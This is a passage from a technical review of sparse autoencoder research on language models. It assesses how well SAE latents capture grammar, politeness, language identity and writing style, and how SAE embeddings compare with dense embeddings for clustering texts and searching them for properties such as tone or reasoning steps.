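| Morphology | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Syntax | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Semantics | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Pragmatics | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

In English, pragmatics scores almost as high as syntax and higher than morphology. This supports Jiang and colleagues' case, because topic cannot explain the score for pragmatics.

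The scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the latents and scored them on the same 50 pairs, and they describe no separate test set. The dictionary has roughly 250,000 latents, judging by their index numbers. If each one fired at random on half of the sentences, about seven would score 0.80 or more by chance. Real latents usually respond in the same way to two nearly identical sentences, so chance should produce fewer high scores than this. But a high score alone is not enough. Three linguists rejected 169 (58%) of the 290 candidate latents they reviewed, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 279 of the 290.

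A more serious problem is that minimal pairs hold the topic constant but not the wording. One pair in the dataset contrasts "My grandmother was a nurse" with "My grandmother worked as a nurse" to test for "be" as a linking verb, but a latent that only detects the word "was" would pass this test. Another pair tests whether the speaker treats something as already known. Its two sentences differ only in the word "the", so a latent for that word would also pass.

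Jing and colleagues tested whether three latents fired only on their own construction and not on similar ones. The past-tense latent fired on 80 of 80 past-tense sentences and on none of 320 sentences with other word endings, such as "-ing" and "-ness". A latent for contrast fired on 76 of 80 contrasting sentences and on none that expressed cause, condition or sequence. A latent for intransitive verbs, which take no object, fired on 74 of 80 sentences with such verbs and on none with other kinds of verb. The contrast latent could simply be detecting the word "but". The intransitive latent is harder to explain this way, because no single word marks an intransitive verb.

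Like most studies in this section, *LinguaLens* has no frozen baseline, so it is unclear how well latents with random encoder directions would do on the same pairs.

A small demonstration with more abstract content used a metaphor that describes the sun as fire without mentioning the sun. At layer 6, a latent for fire was active and a latent for the sun was not. At layer 15, the fire latent had weakened and the sun latent was active. Similarly, a pronoun that referred to an apple activated the apple latent at layer 15 but not at layer 6. These are single examples, but latents that only detected particular words could not produce this pattern.

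The choice of layer may matter a lot. In 50 varied English sentences, the most active linguistic latents were for word forms and basic syntax in layers 0 to 2, complex syntax in layers 3 to 8, discourse and pragmatics in layers 9 to 16, and rhetoric and deeper meaning in later layers. The Goodfire SAE sits at the equivalent of layer 20, which would suit a search for tone or figurative language. Some phenomena are prominent in more than one range, though. Metaphor is among the top ten both in layers 3 to 8 and after layer 16, and politeness is among the top ten both in layers 9 to 16 and after layer 16.

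### Turning latents up and down

Jing and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect what the model writes. They set a latent's strength to 10 or 0 while the model generated text. GPT-4o then judged whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent than in the model's normal output. As a control, they did the same to random latents from the same layer.

If *T* is the success rate for the chosen latents and *C* the rate for the control, the effect of raising a latent is (*T* − *C*)/(1 − *C*) and the effect of switching it off is (*T* − *C*)/*T*. For politeness, the two effects are (0.60 − 0.32)/0.68 = 0.41 and (0.44 − 0.20)/0.44 = 0.55. The final score is again a harmonic mean, multiplied by 100.

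| Phenomenon | Success when raised (chosen / control) | Success when switched off (chosen / control) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 60% / 32% | 44% / 20% | 46.9 |
| Linking verbs | 52% / 24% | 48% / 40% | 22.9 |
| Causality | 32% / 20% | 40% / 36% | 12.0 |
| Past tense | 12% / 4% | 48% / 44% | 8.3 |
| Simile | 72% / 52% | 48% / 52% | 6.9 |

Only politeness shows a clear effect in both directions. Each condition had 50 trials, so the differences of four percentage points for causality and the past tense each represent two texts.

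Switching off the simile latents did slightly worse than switching off random ones. The score is positive only because a special rule replaces a negative effect with half its absolute value. By the printed formula, the result should be 7.6. Under this rule, an intervention with a large negative effect would score higher than one with no effect, so the simile score should not count as evidence that the model relies on these latents.

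Jing and colleagues suggest that other latents compensate when one is missing. For simile and politeness, they changed up to four latents at once, but this had little more effect than changing random latents.

Their examples also raise doubt about the label. When asked for a sentence about winter with the latent turned up, the model wrote "It's an icy haze", which is a metaphor rather than a simile. With the latent off, the writing became plainer overall, and the researchers conclude that the latent also affects vividness. Anyone using it to count similes would probably count a lot of other colourful writing too.

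A weak intervention effect matters little in itself for text analysis, but if several latents together represent a property, a search with only one of them will miss some examples.

### Word classes belong to groups of latents

Parts of speech are a good test of how widely a grammatical property is spread, because linguists have already labelled large collections of ordinary text. For *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used 252,284 English tokens from academic writing, blogs, news, legal texts and other genres, each tagged with one of 17 labels, such as noun, verb or punctuation. They ran the sentences through Llama-3-8B and took the latents of a 131,072-latent SAE at layer 30, close to the output.

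The researchers trained a separate probe for each tag to distinguish tokens with that tag from all others. They used an L1 penalty, which pushes most of a probe's weights to zero and so reveals which latents matter most. They also trained probes on the model's raw activations at layer 30 and at layer 0, where each token has the same vector in every sentence. As a control, they gave every word a random tag and trained a probe to predict it, to see how well a probe could do by memorising words.

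| Input to the probe | Accuracy | F1, averaged over tags |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Raw activations, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Raw activations, layer 0 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE latents with random tags | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 498 selected SAE latents | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 498 other SAE latents, chosen at random | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The layer 0 result suggests that the identity of the word plays more than the minor role Bondielli and colleagues infer from the random tags. At layer 0 the model has not yet processed the context, so a probe there cannot distinguish "drink" as a noun from "drink" as a verb. It still does as well as the SAE latents. Random tags are hard to learn because they have no pattern, whereas the vectors at layer 0 already place many nouns near other nouns. The probe on raw activations at layer 30 was wrong on 8% of tokens and the SAE probe on 12%, so the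 SAE seems to have lost much of what the context adds.

The researchers then asked how many latents each word class needs. They ranked the latents for a tag by their weight in the probe, and found the smallest group in which at least one latent fires on 95% of the tokens with that tag. No tag needed only one. The paper's percentages imply the following group sizes:

| Word class | Latents needed for 95% coverage |
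|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunctions ("and", "or") | 4 |
| Punctuation | 7 |
| Determiners ("the", "this") | 11 |
| Nouns | 34 |
| Verbs | 52 |
| Proper nouns | 60 |
| Adverbs | 72 |
| Adjectives | 81 |

The small groups of latents mostly belong to word classes with few members. Four latents could cover the coordinating conjunctions by detecting individual words, even if no latent represented conjunctions as a class. Bondielli and colleagues make the same point, and interpret the ordering mainly as a measure of how varied the words in each class are.

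Together, the groups for all 17 tags contain 498 different latents, under 0.4% of the dictionary, and a classifier that uses only these is nearly as accurate as one that uses the whole dictionary. So the information about tags is concentrated in a small part of the dictionary, though not in single latents.

The groups also fire on the wrong words. On new text from the same collection, 95% of nouns activated at least one latent in the noun group, but so did an average of about 12% of the tokens in each other class. For the interjection group, the figures were 92% and about 56%. In a set of simple sentences such as "I see the dog", the groups detected 94% of the tokens they should have, but only 19% of their detections were correct. Some of the errors came from latents that respond to the first token of a text. These fired on "I", but when the researchers put a number in front of the sentence,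 they fired on "1." instead.

*LinguaLens* reports fewer latents, at most three per phenomenon at each layer, but the two studies measure different things. A latent can separate 50 prepared pairs well and still cover only a fraction of the cases in ordinary text, so the part-of-speech study is the better guide to searching real documents. Ordinary software can already count adjectives well without an SAE, but if adjectives need 81 latents, a property such as formality may need many too.

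The result does not seem to depend on the layer. The selected latents totaled 530 at layer 2 and 501 at layer 15, and accuracy barely changed.

### Grammar that several languages share

Minimal pairs leave open whether a latent responds to a grammatical property or to particular words. Experiments across languages address this problem. For example, a latent for plurals that fires on "dogs", "chiens" and their Turkish equivalent is unlikely to be detecting particular words.

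Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, whose training data is mostly English, and Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a probe on the model's activations. They then estimated how much the probe's output depended on each SAE latent and kept the 32 most influential.

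Up to 50% of these latents were the same across languages. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Some of this overlap could come from general-purpose latents that affect every probe. The overlap between different concepts, which averaged 13.9%, gives an idea of how much. It was much higher for some related pairs, reaching 40.6% for singular and masculine, which many languages express with the same word ending.

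Removing every latent that mattered in at least two languages cut the probes' performance on Llama to 61% on average, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents cut it to 64%, so this small set is enough to account for most of the drop. These figures measure the probes' performance, not whether the model itself would stop producing correct grammar.

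To test how latents affect the model's behaviour, Brinkmann and colleagues ran a translation experiment with English, French, German and Turkish. They picked one multilingual latent per concept and set it to a high value while the model translated a sentence. This often changed the intended concept, such as present tense to past, and rarely affected others. For some concepts, changing a single latent was usually not enough. The value had to be tuned for each concept and language, usually to well above any that occurs naturally, and the output sometimes became nonsense.

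The SAEs' latents work across languages even though the SAEs were trained on mostly English text. However, when Jing and colleagues compared 24 matched phenomena in Chinese and English, the two languages shared more latents for semantics and pragmatics than for morphology and syntax. Chinese has very little inflection, which may explain some of the difference.

Other latents identify a language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Llama 3.2 1B that fire often in one of 15 languages and less than half as often in any other. Of about two million latents across all the model's layers, 540 qualified. They were mostly in the middle to late layers, while latents shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. A classifier that counts how often each language's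 latents fire identified languages about as well as fastText, a standard tool.

The labels are less useful than the latents here. One of the English latents is labelled as "conversational and narrative fragments", with idioms, filler words and repetitions, and another as dates, numbers and names in formal writing. Neither label mentions English. The labelling model received only examples in which the latent was active, nearly all of them English, and described what they seemed to have in common. A search of the labels for "English" would therefore miss both latents. A search for "conversational" would return the first, although it fires on most English text.

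### Plurals have latents and singulars mostly do not

An SAE can capture a distinction, such as singular versus plural, while having a latent for only one side of it. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced how a model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the men in the park". They worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a very small model, and trained SAEs on the separate outputs of its layers.

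The researchers found several latents that fire on plural nouns. Lowering these latents to the values they have on singular nouns made the model favour singular verbs, and raising them on singular nouns had the opposite effect, though usually a weaker one. Almost no latents fired on singular nouns instead. The researchers conclude that the model treats the singular as the default and marks only the plural, as many linguists think English does.

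The same pattern appeared in the word vectors of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a single exception in Llama. These two models had fewer latents for grammatical number than Pythia, and in each model one of them dominated. In Llama, swapping that latent's value produced between a third and nearly all of the difference between a singular and a plural subject, depending on the type of sentence.

Because of this asymmetry, someone using SAE embeddings to find texts about a single customer rather than several may find no "singular" latent. The absence of the plural latent is a poor substitute, because one plural noun anywhere in the text leaves that latent active after max-pooling, even if every other noun is singular. The same could happen with any property that a model treats as the default, perhaps including a neutral tone or the active voice.

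Pythia's plural latents also split by meaning. One fires mostly on words for people, such as "women", "teachers" and "farmers", another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on words connected with art, religion and communication. So even when a latent has a clear grammatical role, its activation can depend partly on topic. If a user mistook the first latent for a general plural latent, texts about farmers would seem to contain more plurals than texts about lamps.

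Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a latent that strongly promoted plural verbs when they forced it on after phrases such as "the men that the dog sees". But in normal use it tracked the other noun, "dog", and did not affect the choice of the verb that agrees with "men". The effect of forcing a latent on is therefore a poor guide to what its natural activity indicates about a text.

They also found that SAEs for an untrained copy of Pythia-70M explained about as much variance as those for the trained model, even though the untrained model's output has no grammar. This supports the earlier caution about reconstruction scores.

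### Latents that are active much of the time

Some latents fire so often that researchers have suspected they are training faults. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the directions of these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned hardly any frequently active latents. Such latents did reappear when they instead removed the directions of the same number of ordinary latents before training. So the SAE learns frequently active latents because of something in the activations.

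The directions of some of these latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. The paragraph latents appear to follow real breaks in the content, since they did not treat added line breaks as new paragraphs. In the early layers, other latents separate what the researchers call meaningful words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) from function words such as "the" and "in". Whether a token was a meaningful word predicted whether these latents fired, with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most narrower classes, such as verbs alone, were worse predictors. This agrees with Bondielli and colleagues' finding that latents and word classes rarely match one to one.

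Another group of latents changes meaning from one text to the next. These latents often come in pairs with opposite directions, and a pair seems to indicate which of two ideas a passage is currently about. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, Sun and colleagues forced one latent in a pair to activate and had the model continue the text. They then asked another language model which of the two ideas the continuation resembled.

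The judge rated 2% to 5% of the continuations unclear when it was shown examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The researchers cannot rule out that these latents stand for a very general property that nobody has named. But if their meaning changes from text to text, no fixed label can be right, however many examples the labelling model is given.

Frequently active latents add little to SAE embeddings. If a latent fires independently on 10% of tokens, the chance that it never fires in a 100-token document is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, so a binarised embedding would mark it as present in practically every document. Its maximum strength could still vary, but for latents that track position in the text, this would partly measure the document's length. Jiang and colleagues' method of comparing collections would pick out few such latents, because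 they appear equally often in both collections. Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of the frequently active latents and suspect that some are only noisy mixtures of rarer features.

### Do autoencoders favour shallow patterns?

Most of the evidence so far concerns properties that a few words can reveal. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* argues that ordinary SAEs capture these properties best, at the expense of higher-level concepts. Its examples of typical latents include one for "The" at the start of a sentence and one for the full stop at the end. According to the paper, language models also represent deeper content, but SAEs tend to miss whatever stays constant across a passage because their training treats tokens as independent. *Priors in Time* gives the same explanation.

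The remedy is to split the dictionary. One-fifth of the latents are high-level and the rest are low-level. The high-level latents must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the low-level ones then help with whatever remains. An extra term in the loss rewards high-level latents for staying similar from one token to the next. With *N* passages in a batch, half of this term is

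$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\, s\big(\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_t, \mathbf{z}^{(i)}_{t-1}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\, s\big(\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_t, \mathbf{z}^{(j)}_{t-1}\big)}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_t$ is the list of high-level latents on one token of passage *i*, $\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_{t-1}$ is the list on the token before it, and *s* is their cosine similarity. The other half is the same with the two tokens swapped.

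Suppose there are two passages, and a token has a similarity of 0.9 with the previous token in its own passage and 0.1 with the one in the other passage. Its contribution to the loss is −log(e^0.9/(e^0.9 + e^0.1)), or about 0.37. If both similarities are 0.9, the contribution rises to log 2, or about 0.69. To keep the loss low, the SAE's high-level latents must therefore stay steady within a passage and differ between passages.

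The researchers trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and 20 active per token, and compared them with two standard designs. They labelled each token in a set of multiple-choice exam questions by exam subject, source question and part of speech. On a two-dimensional map of the Pythia latents, tokens from an ordinary Matryoshka SAE clustered clearly by part of speech and very little by subject or question. With the new method, the high-level latents clustered by subject and question, and the low-level ones more by part of speech. Probes on Gemma supported the same division, and they report that reconstruction stayed competitive with ordinary SAEs.

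The complaint partly supports Jiang and colleagues. The paper labels "semantics" by exam subject, such as European history or professional medicine, which most people would call the topic. An SAE that groups tokens by part of speech and neglects the exam subject certainly captures more than topic. If the paper is right, the properties that SAEs may miss are those that last through a passage, including topic, tone, intent and style of argument.

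The size of the risk is harder to judge. Ordinary SAEs do have some latents that stay active across many tokens. In Solinsky and Pakhomov's study, one latent for plural subjects stayed active on every token of a long relative clause, and some of Sun and colleagues' latents stay active for whole stretches of text. The exam tests also evaluate tokens one by one, a stricter requirement than Jiang and colleagues set for their pooled documents.

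It is also unclear whether the remedy would help with tone or reasoning. The extra loss rewards any difference between passages in the same batch, and in a random sample of web pages, books and code, topic is probably the easiest difference to detect. The new latents could therefore capture topic better without capturing style any better. Training on batches of passages that share a topic but differ in style could test this, because topic would no longer help to tell the passages apart.

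## Comparisons with text embeddings on style, form and reasoning

Some latents clearly respond to grammar, politeness and other properties besides topic. But dense embeddings might carry the same information, in which case an SAE embedding would add only labels. Jiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of embedding by predicting latents from dense embeddings, grouping documents, and searching for documents with a particular property.

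### Predicting latents from dense embeddings

If a dense embedding contains the same information as a latent, a classifier should be able to predict from the embedding whether the latent fired. Jiang and colleagues tried this on 10,000 responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different language models. For each latent, they trained a classifier on 80% of the responses and tested it on the rest.

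Each classifier was scored by its average precision. The classifier ranks the test responses from most to least likely to activate the latent. Each response that did activate the latent is then given a score, which is the share of responses ranked at or above it, including itself, that activated the latent. Average precision is the mean of these scores. For example, if a latent fires in two of ten responses and the classifier ranks those two first and fourth, their scores are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75.

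A random ranking scores roughly the latent's frequency, *f*, which makes common latents look easy to predict. Jiang and colleagues corrected for this with normalised average precision:

$$\text{NAP} = \frac{\text{AP} - f}{1 - f}$$

A random ranking now scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. In the example, the normalised score is (0.75 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.69.

Even among latents of similar frequency, some were much easier to predict than others. These are some of the published examples from the top and bottom tenths:

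| Easiest to predict | Hardest to predict |
|---|---|
| Musical artists and their work | Colours in code or page styling |
| Renewable and non-renewable energy | Attempts to do something difficult |
| Religious ceremonies | Command-line arguments |
| Silver, copper or bronze | Web addresses |
| The chemical industry | "The" before a general or abstract noun |
| Conditional statements and hypothetical scenarios | Businesses and their activities |

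The easy latents are mostly about subject matter, as Jiang and colleagues expected, but a latent for hypothetical scenarios is also easy and one for businesses is hard. Several of the hard latents also have little to do with style, such as the one for web addresses, which are a minor piece of content in a long answer. The difference seems to be whether a latent captures what a response is mainly about or something that appears somewhere in it.

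A low score can have several causes. The dense embedding may lack the information, or contain it in a form that the classifier cannot use. The classifier may have had too few examples, since a latent that fires in 2% of responses provides only about 160 positive cases. The latent may also fire erratically, because of absorption or false activations, so that nothing could predict it well.

Jiang and colleagues checked for erratic latents by relabelling a sample of 20 of the easiest and hardest latents and testing the labels. The labels of hard latents were about as accurate as those of easy ones. This makes it unlikely that the hard latents are just noise, although a latent can have an accurate label and still miss many cases. The test is good evidence that an SAE embedding does more than label the information in a dense embedding. It doesn't show that the difference is in style or reasoning.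 It also runs in only one direction, so dense embeddings may contain information that no latent captures.

### Grouping texts by how they are written

To cluster documents, Jiang and colleagues binarise the SAE embeddings and compare each pair of documents by Jaccard similarity. This is the number of latents active in both documents divided by the number active in at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

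Take three short messages, each with five active latents:

| Message | Latents about content | Latents about tone |
|---|---|---|
| A: formal email about a dog | dogs, pets, vets | formal tone, polite request |
| B: chatty text about a dog | dogs, pets, vets | slang, excitement |
| C: formal email about an invoice | invoices, payments, dates | formal tone, polite request |

Messages A and B share three latents out of seven, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. Messages A and C share two out of eight, which gives 0.25. The two messages about dogs, A and B, are therefore the more similar pair. If the user keeps only the tone latents, the similarity of A and B falls to 0 and that of A and C rises to 1, so the two formal emails, A and C, become the more similar pair.

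The next step is spectral clustering. The algorithm treats the documents as a network, with stronger links between more similar documents, and approximates the split that cuts the least total link strength. To do this, it computes a few coordinates for each document from the whole table of similarities, then groups documents whose coordinates are close.

To select latents, the user types a phrase such as "writing style", or a language model can suggest one, and the software keeps the latents whose labels have dense embeddings closest to that of the phrase. Choosing by hand from 61,521 labels would take too long. The method therefore still uses dense embeddings, but only to match a phrase with short labels.

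The first test used 960 news paragraphs written by a language model. They varied in topic (health, technology, sports or politics), sentiment (positive or negative), time frame (past, present or future) and style (factual or narrative). The SAE embeddings could separate the paragraphs by any of these four properties when the right latents were selected. Ordinary dense embeddings mostly grouped the paragraphs by topic, as did Instructor-Large, a 2023 embedding model that accepts instructions about which properties of a text to emphasize.

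This was a favourable test for the SAE. A model told to write a "narrative" or "negative" paragraph probably makes the property more obvious than most journalists would. The instruction-following baseline was also fairly old. Jiang and colleagues used a newer one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, in their search experiments but not for clustering.

The second test used 1,000 human-written solutions from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. Jiang and colleagues kept the 500 latents with labels closest to "step by step reasoning" and divided the solutions into three groups. They used a language model to describe each group, then used one to assign every solution to a group from the descriptions alone. A group's accuracy is the share of its solutions that the model assigned back to it, and random assignment would score about 0.33.

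They also measured how tightly each group held together in the dense embeddings, using conductance, which reflects how strongly the members of a group resemble texts outside it compared with one another. A z-score compares the group's conductance with that of random groups of the same size. A score near zero means that the group is about as tightly packed as a random one, and a large negative score means that it is much more tightly packed.

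| Method | Group | Accuracy | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense embedding | Time, distance and speed | 0.417 | −16.0 |
| | Costs and purchases | 0.938 | −45.9 |
| | Counting objects | 0.981 | −22.4 |
| Instructor-Large | Time and duration | 0.515 | −15.0 |
| | Money | 0.978 | −40.1 |
| | Counting objects | 0.879 | −21.6 |
| SAE, reasoning latents | Procedures with "First" and "Then" | 0.753 | −2.36 |
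| | Explanations with "so" and "since" | 0.548 | −4.22 |
| | Direct calculation | 0.731 | −4.26 |

Both dense methods grouped the solutions by the problem's subject, even though Jiang and colleagues had told Instructor-Large to represent the solutions' reasoning style, while the SAE grouped them by how they were written. The SAE's z-scores are close to zero, so the dense embedding hardly reflects its groups. That alone would prove little, because a random grouping would also have a z-score near zero, but the accuracies are well above chance, so the SAE's groups are also recognisable.

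Still, the result is weaker evidence that SAE embeddings capture ways of reasoning than that they capture form. The three groups differ in how the solutions are presented, but the underlying arithmetic could be identical. A simple count of common connecting words such as "first", "then", "so" and "since" might also have found similar groups, and Jiang and colleagues did not include such a baseline here.

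A similar experiment on short film descriptions from IMDb went less well. With all latents included, the SAE grouped the descriptions largely by how they began, such as by naming the main character or with the phrase "The story of". When Jiang and colleagues asked for groups based on how characters were described, the five SAE groups had accuracies of 0.355, 0.335, 0.714, 0.171 and 0.403. Random assignment would score about 0.2. The lowest accuracy was for a group labelled as people uniting for a common purpose, so that label did not help identify which films were in the group. Despite the instruction, Instructor-Large grouped the films mostly by genre, but its groups had a higher average accuracy, 0.64 against 0.40 for the SAE.

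On larger and more varied collections, unfiltered SAE embeddings still cluster texts by topic. Jiang and colleagues divided chat prompts, chat responses and a sample of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text for training language models, into as many as 50 groups. The SAE groups were about as accurate as those from dense embeddings, though more uneven. Their descriptions were also similar, with entries such as "Zoological Species Descriptions". Most of the advantage in controlling the clusters therefore comes from selecting latents by label.

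### Why sentiment and emotion clusters failed

Selecting latents did not help to group the tweets in two standard collections, one labelled by sentiment and the other by emotion. Neither the SAE embeddings nor the dense ones produced groups that matched the labels. Jiang and colleagues tried various search phrases and numbers of latents without finding a good combination.

This is probably because Jaccard similarity weights every latent equally. If the dictionary has forty latents for kinds of sadness and two for surprise, two sad tweets can differ on many latents and look unrelated. The clusters may then separate grief from disappointment before they separate sadness from surprise. For this reason, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* describes SAE embeddings as an "alternative lens" rather than a strictly better representation.

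The latents probably contain information about sentiment. Korznikov and colleagues' probes could identify a range of properties, including the sentiment of reviews, from only a few latents, but they had labelled examples to show which latents mattered, and clustering does not. The failure on tweets also makes the success with synthetic news look less general, because sentiment was one of the four properties that the SAE separated there. Real tweets are short, and their sentiment is often mixed or implied, so there may be few relevant latents for clustering to use.

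### Searching for a property

Jiang and colleagues tested what they call property-based retrieval, in which the user wants texts with a certain tone, format or way of reasoning. Most search benchmarks instead test searches for texts that answer a question or cover a subject. Their method first finds latents whose labels resemble the query. A language model can then discard irrelevant latents and rank the rest. Each document's score is a weighted sum of how strongly it activates each chosen latent.

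For example, suppose two latents match a query about hedging, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A response with strengths of 2 and 4 on these latents scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6. A temperature setting controls how widely the weight is spread. At a very low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to the best-ranked latent, which worked badly on every collection. Labels are often imprecise, and most latents are narrower than the properties people search for.

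The benchmark has six collections of 10,000 texts each: Chatbot Arena prompts, Chatbot Arena responses, reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, documents from the Pile, biology abstracts, and short stories from Reddit. Jiang and colleagues wrote 30 to 50 queries for each collection and used a language model to label which texts satisfied each query.

The SAE was compared with six other methods. Three used dense embeddings of the query and the documents, one each from OpenAI, Gemini and Qwen, and the Qwen model was also instructed to look for properties. The other three first asked a language model for phrases that a matching text might contain. For a query about repetition, it might write "The sky is blue. The sky is blue." One method searched for these phrases with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by matching words and gives more weight to rare ones. The other two searched with dense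 embeddings of the phrases, from OpenAI or Gemini, and merged the resulting rankings.

The OpenAI method with generated phrases was the strongest competitor. The scores below are average precision, averaged over queries, with one setting for each method across all the collections:

| Collection | OpenAI with generated phrases | SAE | Both rankings merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
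| Chat responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The SAE is clearly ahead on three collections, about level on two and behind on one. Its average is 0.438, compared with 0.416 for the OpenAI method. Merging the two rankings raises the average to 0.492, a much larger gain than switching from one method to the other, and helps on every collection except reasoning traces. The two methods evidently find different documents, which is stronger evidence than the SAE's small lead that SAEs capture something extra.

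Jiang and colleagues suggest that the SAE does best on text resembling its chat training data. The results at these settings fit that only loosely, since the SAE's only clear loss is on chat prompts and one of its largest leads is on Reddit stories. For reasoning traces, Jiang and colleagues suspect that max-pooling helps by preserving brief steps in long texts.

### Where the autoencoder gains and loses

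Results for individual queries say more about what the latents capture. The examples below are among those with the largest changes in each direction, and they use the best settings for each collection:

| Property | OpenAI with generated phrases | SAE | What the SAE's top latent detects, according to its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt mixes languages | 0.235 | 0.810 | A user's turn in a multilingual conversation |
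| Response repeats itself or is stuck in a loop | 0.129 | 0.532 | A model stuck in a repetitive loop |
| Reasoning uses a mental picture | 0.192 | 0.667 | Creating mental images |
| Story involves time travel | 0.386 | 0.721 | Journeys through time |
| Response is concise | 0.657 | 0.434 | Instructions asking for brevity |
| Document has an angry tone | 0.462 | 0.176 | Hostile actions being carried out |
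| Prompt asks for a story | 0.719 | 0.110 | Requests for creative writing |
| Document asks a programming question | 0.759 | 0.197 | Requests for maths or programming explanations |

Repetition is a good case for the SAE because a text can repeat anything, so there is no typical vocabulary to search for. One of the SAE's top results was a recipe that kept listing diced tomato, diced onion and garlic. The OpenAI method, which searched with phrases like the one about the blue sky, returned "Grass is green."

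For concise responses, it is the SAE that fails to distinguish a text about a property from a text that has it. Dense embeddings made the same kind of mistake when they returned a document about loops. The SAE's top latent detects requests for brevity, which a brief answer need not contain. The scoring method may make this worse because it adds up activations, and a short answer gives each latent fewer chances to fire.

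The angry documents are a similar case, since a text's tone can differ from what its subject suggests, as in a calm description of an attack. Tone is one of the main properties that Jiang and colleagues hope to capture, but the dense method found it much more reliably. The dictionary may well contain suitable latents for anger that the label search ranked too low.

Poorly matched labels cannot explain every loss. The label "Requests for creative writing" matches the query about stories almost exactly, but the SAE scored only 0.110. The latent may miss many requests, or fire on other kinds of writing task. Someone using an SAE for search could not tell this from the label and would have to look at the results.

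The SAE's gains also extend to topics such as time travel, and it did much better on biology abstracts about drug discovery and information theory. Having a precise latent for the search target seems to matter more than whether the target is a topic or a style.

### How much weight the search results can bear

Jiang and colleagues chose the temperature and the number of generated phrases by average score on the same collections and queries used for their reported results. This probably makes both methods look somewhat better than they would on new queries. The plain embedding baselines had no comparable setting to tune. The best temperature also varied between collections, with higher values working better on chat responses and the Pile, so someone with a new collection would not know in advance which temperature to use.

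The choice of queries matters more. Jiang and colleagues wrote them to cover properties that practitioners might want, such as toxicity, document types and reasoning steps. People who have spent months reading SAE labels could easily think of properties that have a matching latent, even without meaning to. Many queries also describe what "the model" or "the user" does, as many Goodfire labels do. Queries from people who had never seen the dictionary would be a fairer test.

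A language model judged relevance by reading each text with a batch of queries and answering yes or no to each query. It could have misjudged subtle properties, and its errors might favour one method. The SAE's large losses at least show that the benchmark doesn't simply reward whatever the SAE returns.

The SAE's advantage in search can disappear if a language model reranks the results. Jiang and colleagues had a model reorder the 50 highest-ranked texts from each method, then measured what share of the top ten were relevant. Before reranking, the SAE was ahead of the OpenAI method on four of the six collections. Afterwards, each was ahead on three, and the differences were mostly small. With reranking, both methods gave good results on most of the collections, but on reasoning traces only about six of the top ten texts were relevant with either.

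### Autoencoders trained on retrieval embeddings

The SAE embedding compared so far differs from the dense embeddings both in using a sparse dictionary and in coming from Llama's activations on individual tokens. Training an SAE on the dense embeddings themselves helps to separate the effects of these two differences.

In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained an SAE on embeddings from SimLM, a search model that turns each passage into one vector. The SAE represents each vector as a short list of latents. The training data came from about 8.8 million web passages and half a million search queries in MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset.

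The latents shown are mostly about subject matter. For a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s, the five strongest latents had labels about financial benchmarks of 1960, income, the culture and fashion of the 1960s and 1970s, inflation, and salary trends. None described the passage's tone or its heavy use of statistics. This evidence is limited because MS MARCO passages are mostly informational and vary less in style than chat or fiction. But we would expect this result if SimLM's training had removed most traces of tone, since an SAE cannot restore them.

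The labels describe content well. When people were shown a passage's latents with their labels and strengths, they picked the right passage from ten candidates 94% of the time. The nine wrong passages were chosen at random, so knowing the topic would usually have been enough to identify the right one.

Park and colleagues also searched with the latents directly. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, an average over queries. Each query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second and so on, and 0 if it is outside the top ten. The latents scored 0.368, about 90% of the 0.411 for SimLM's original vectors and about twice the 0.183 for BM25, which matches words.

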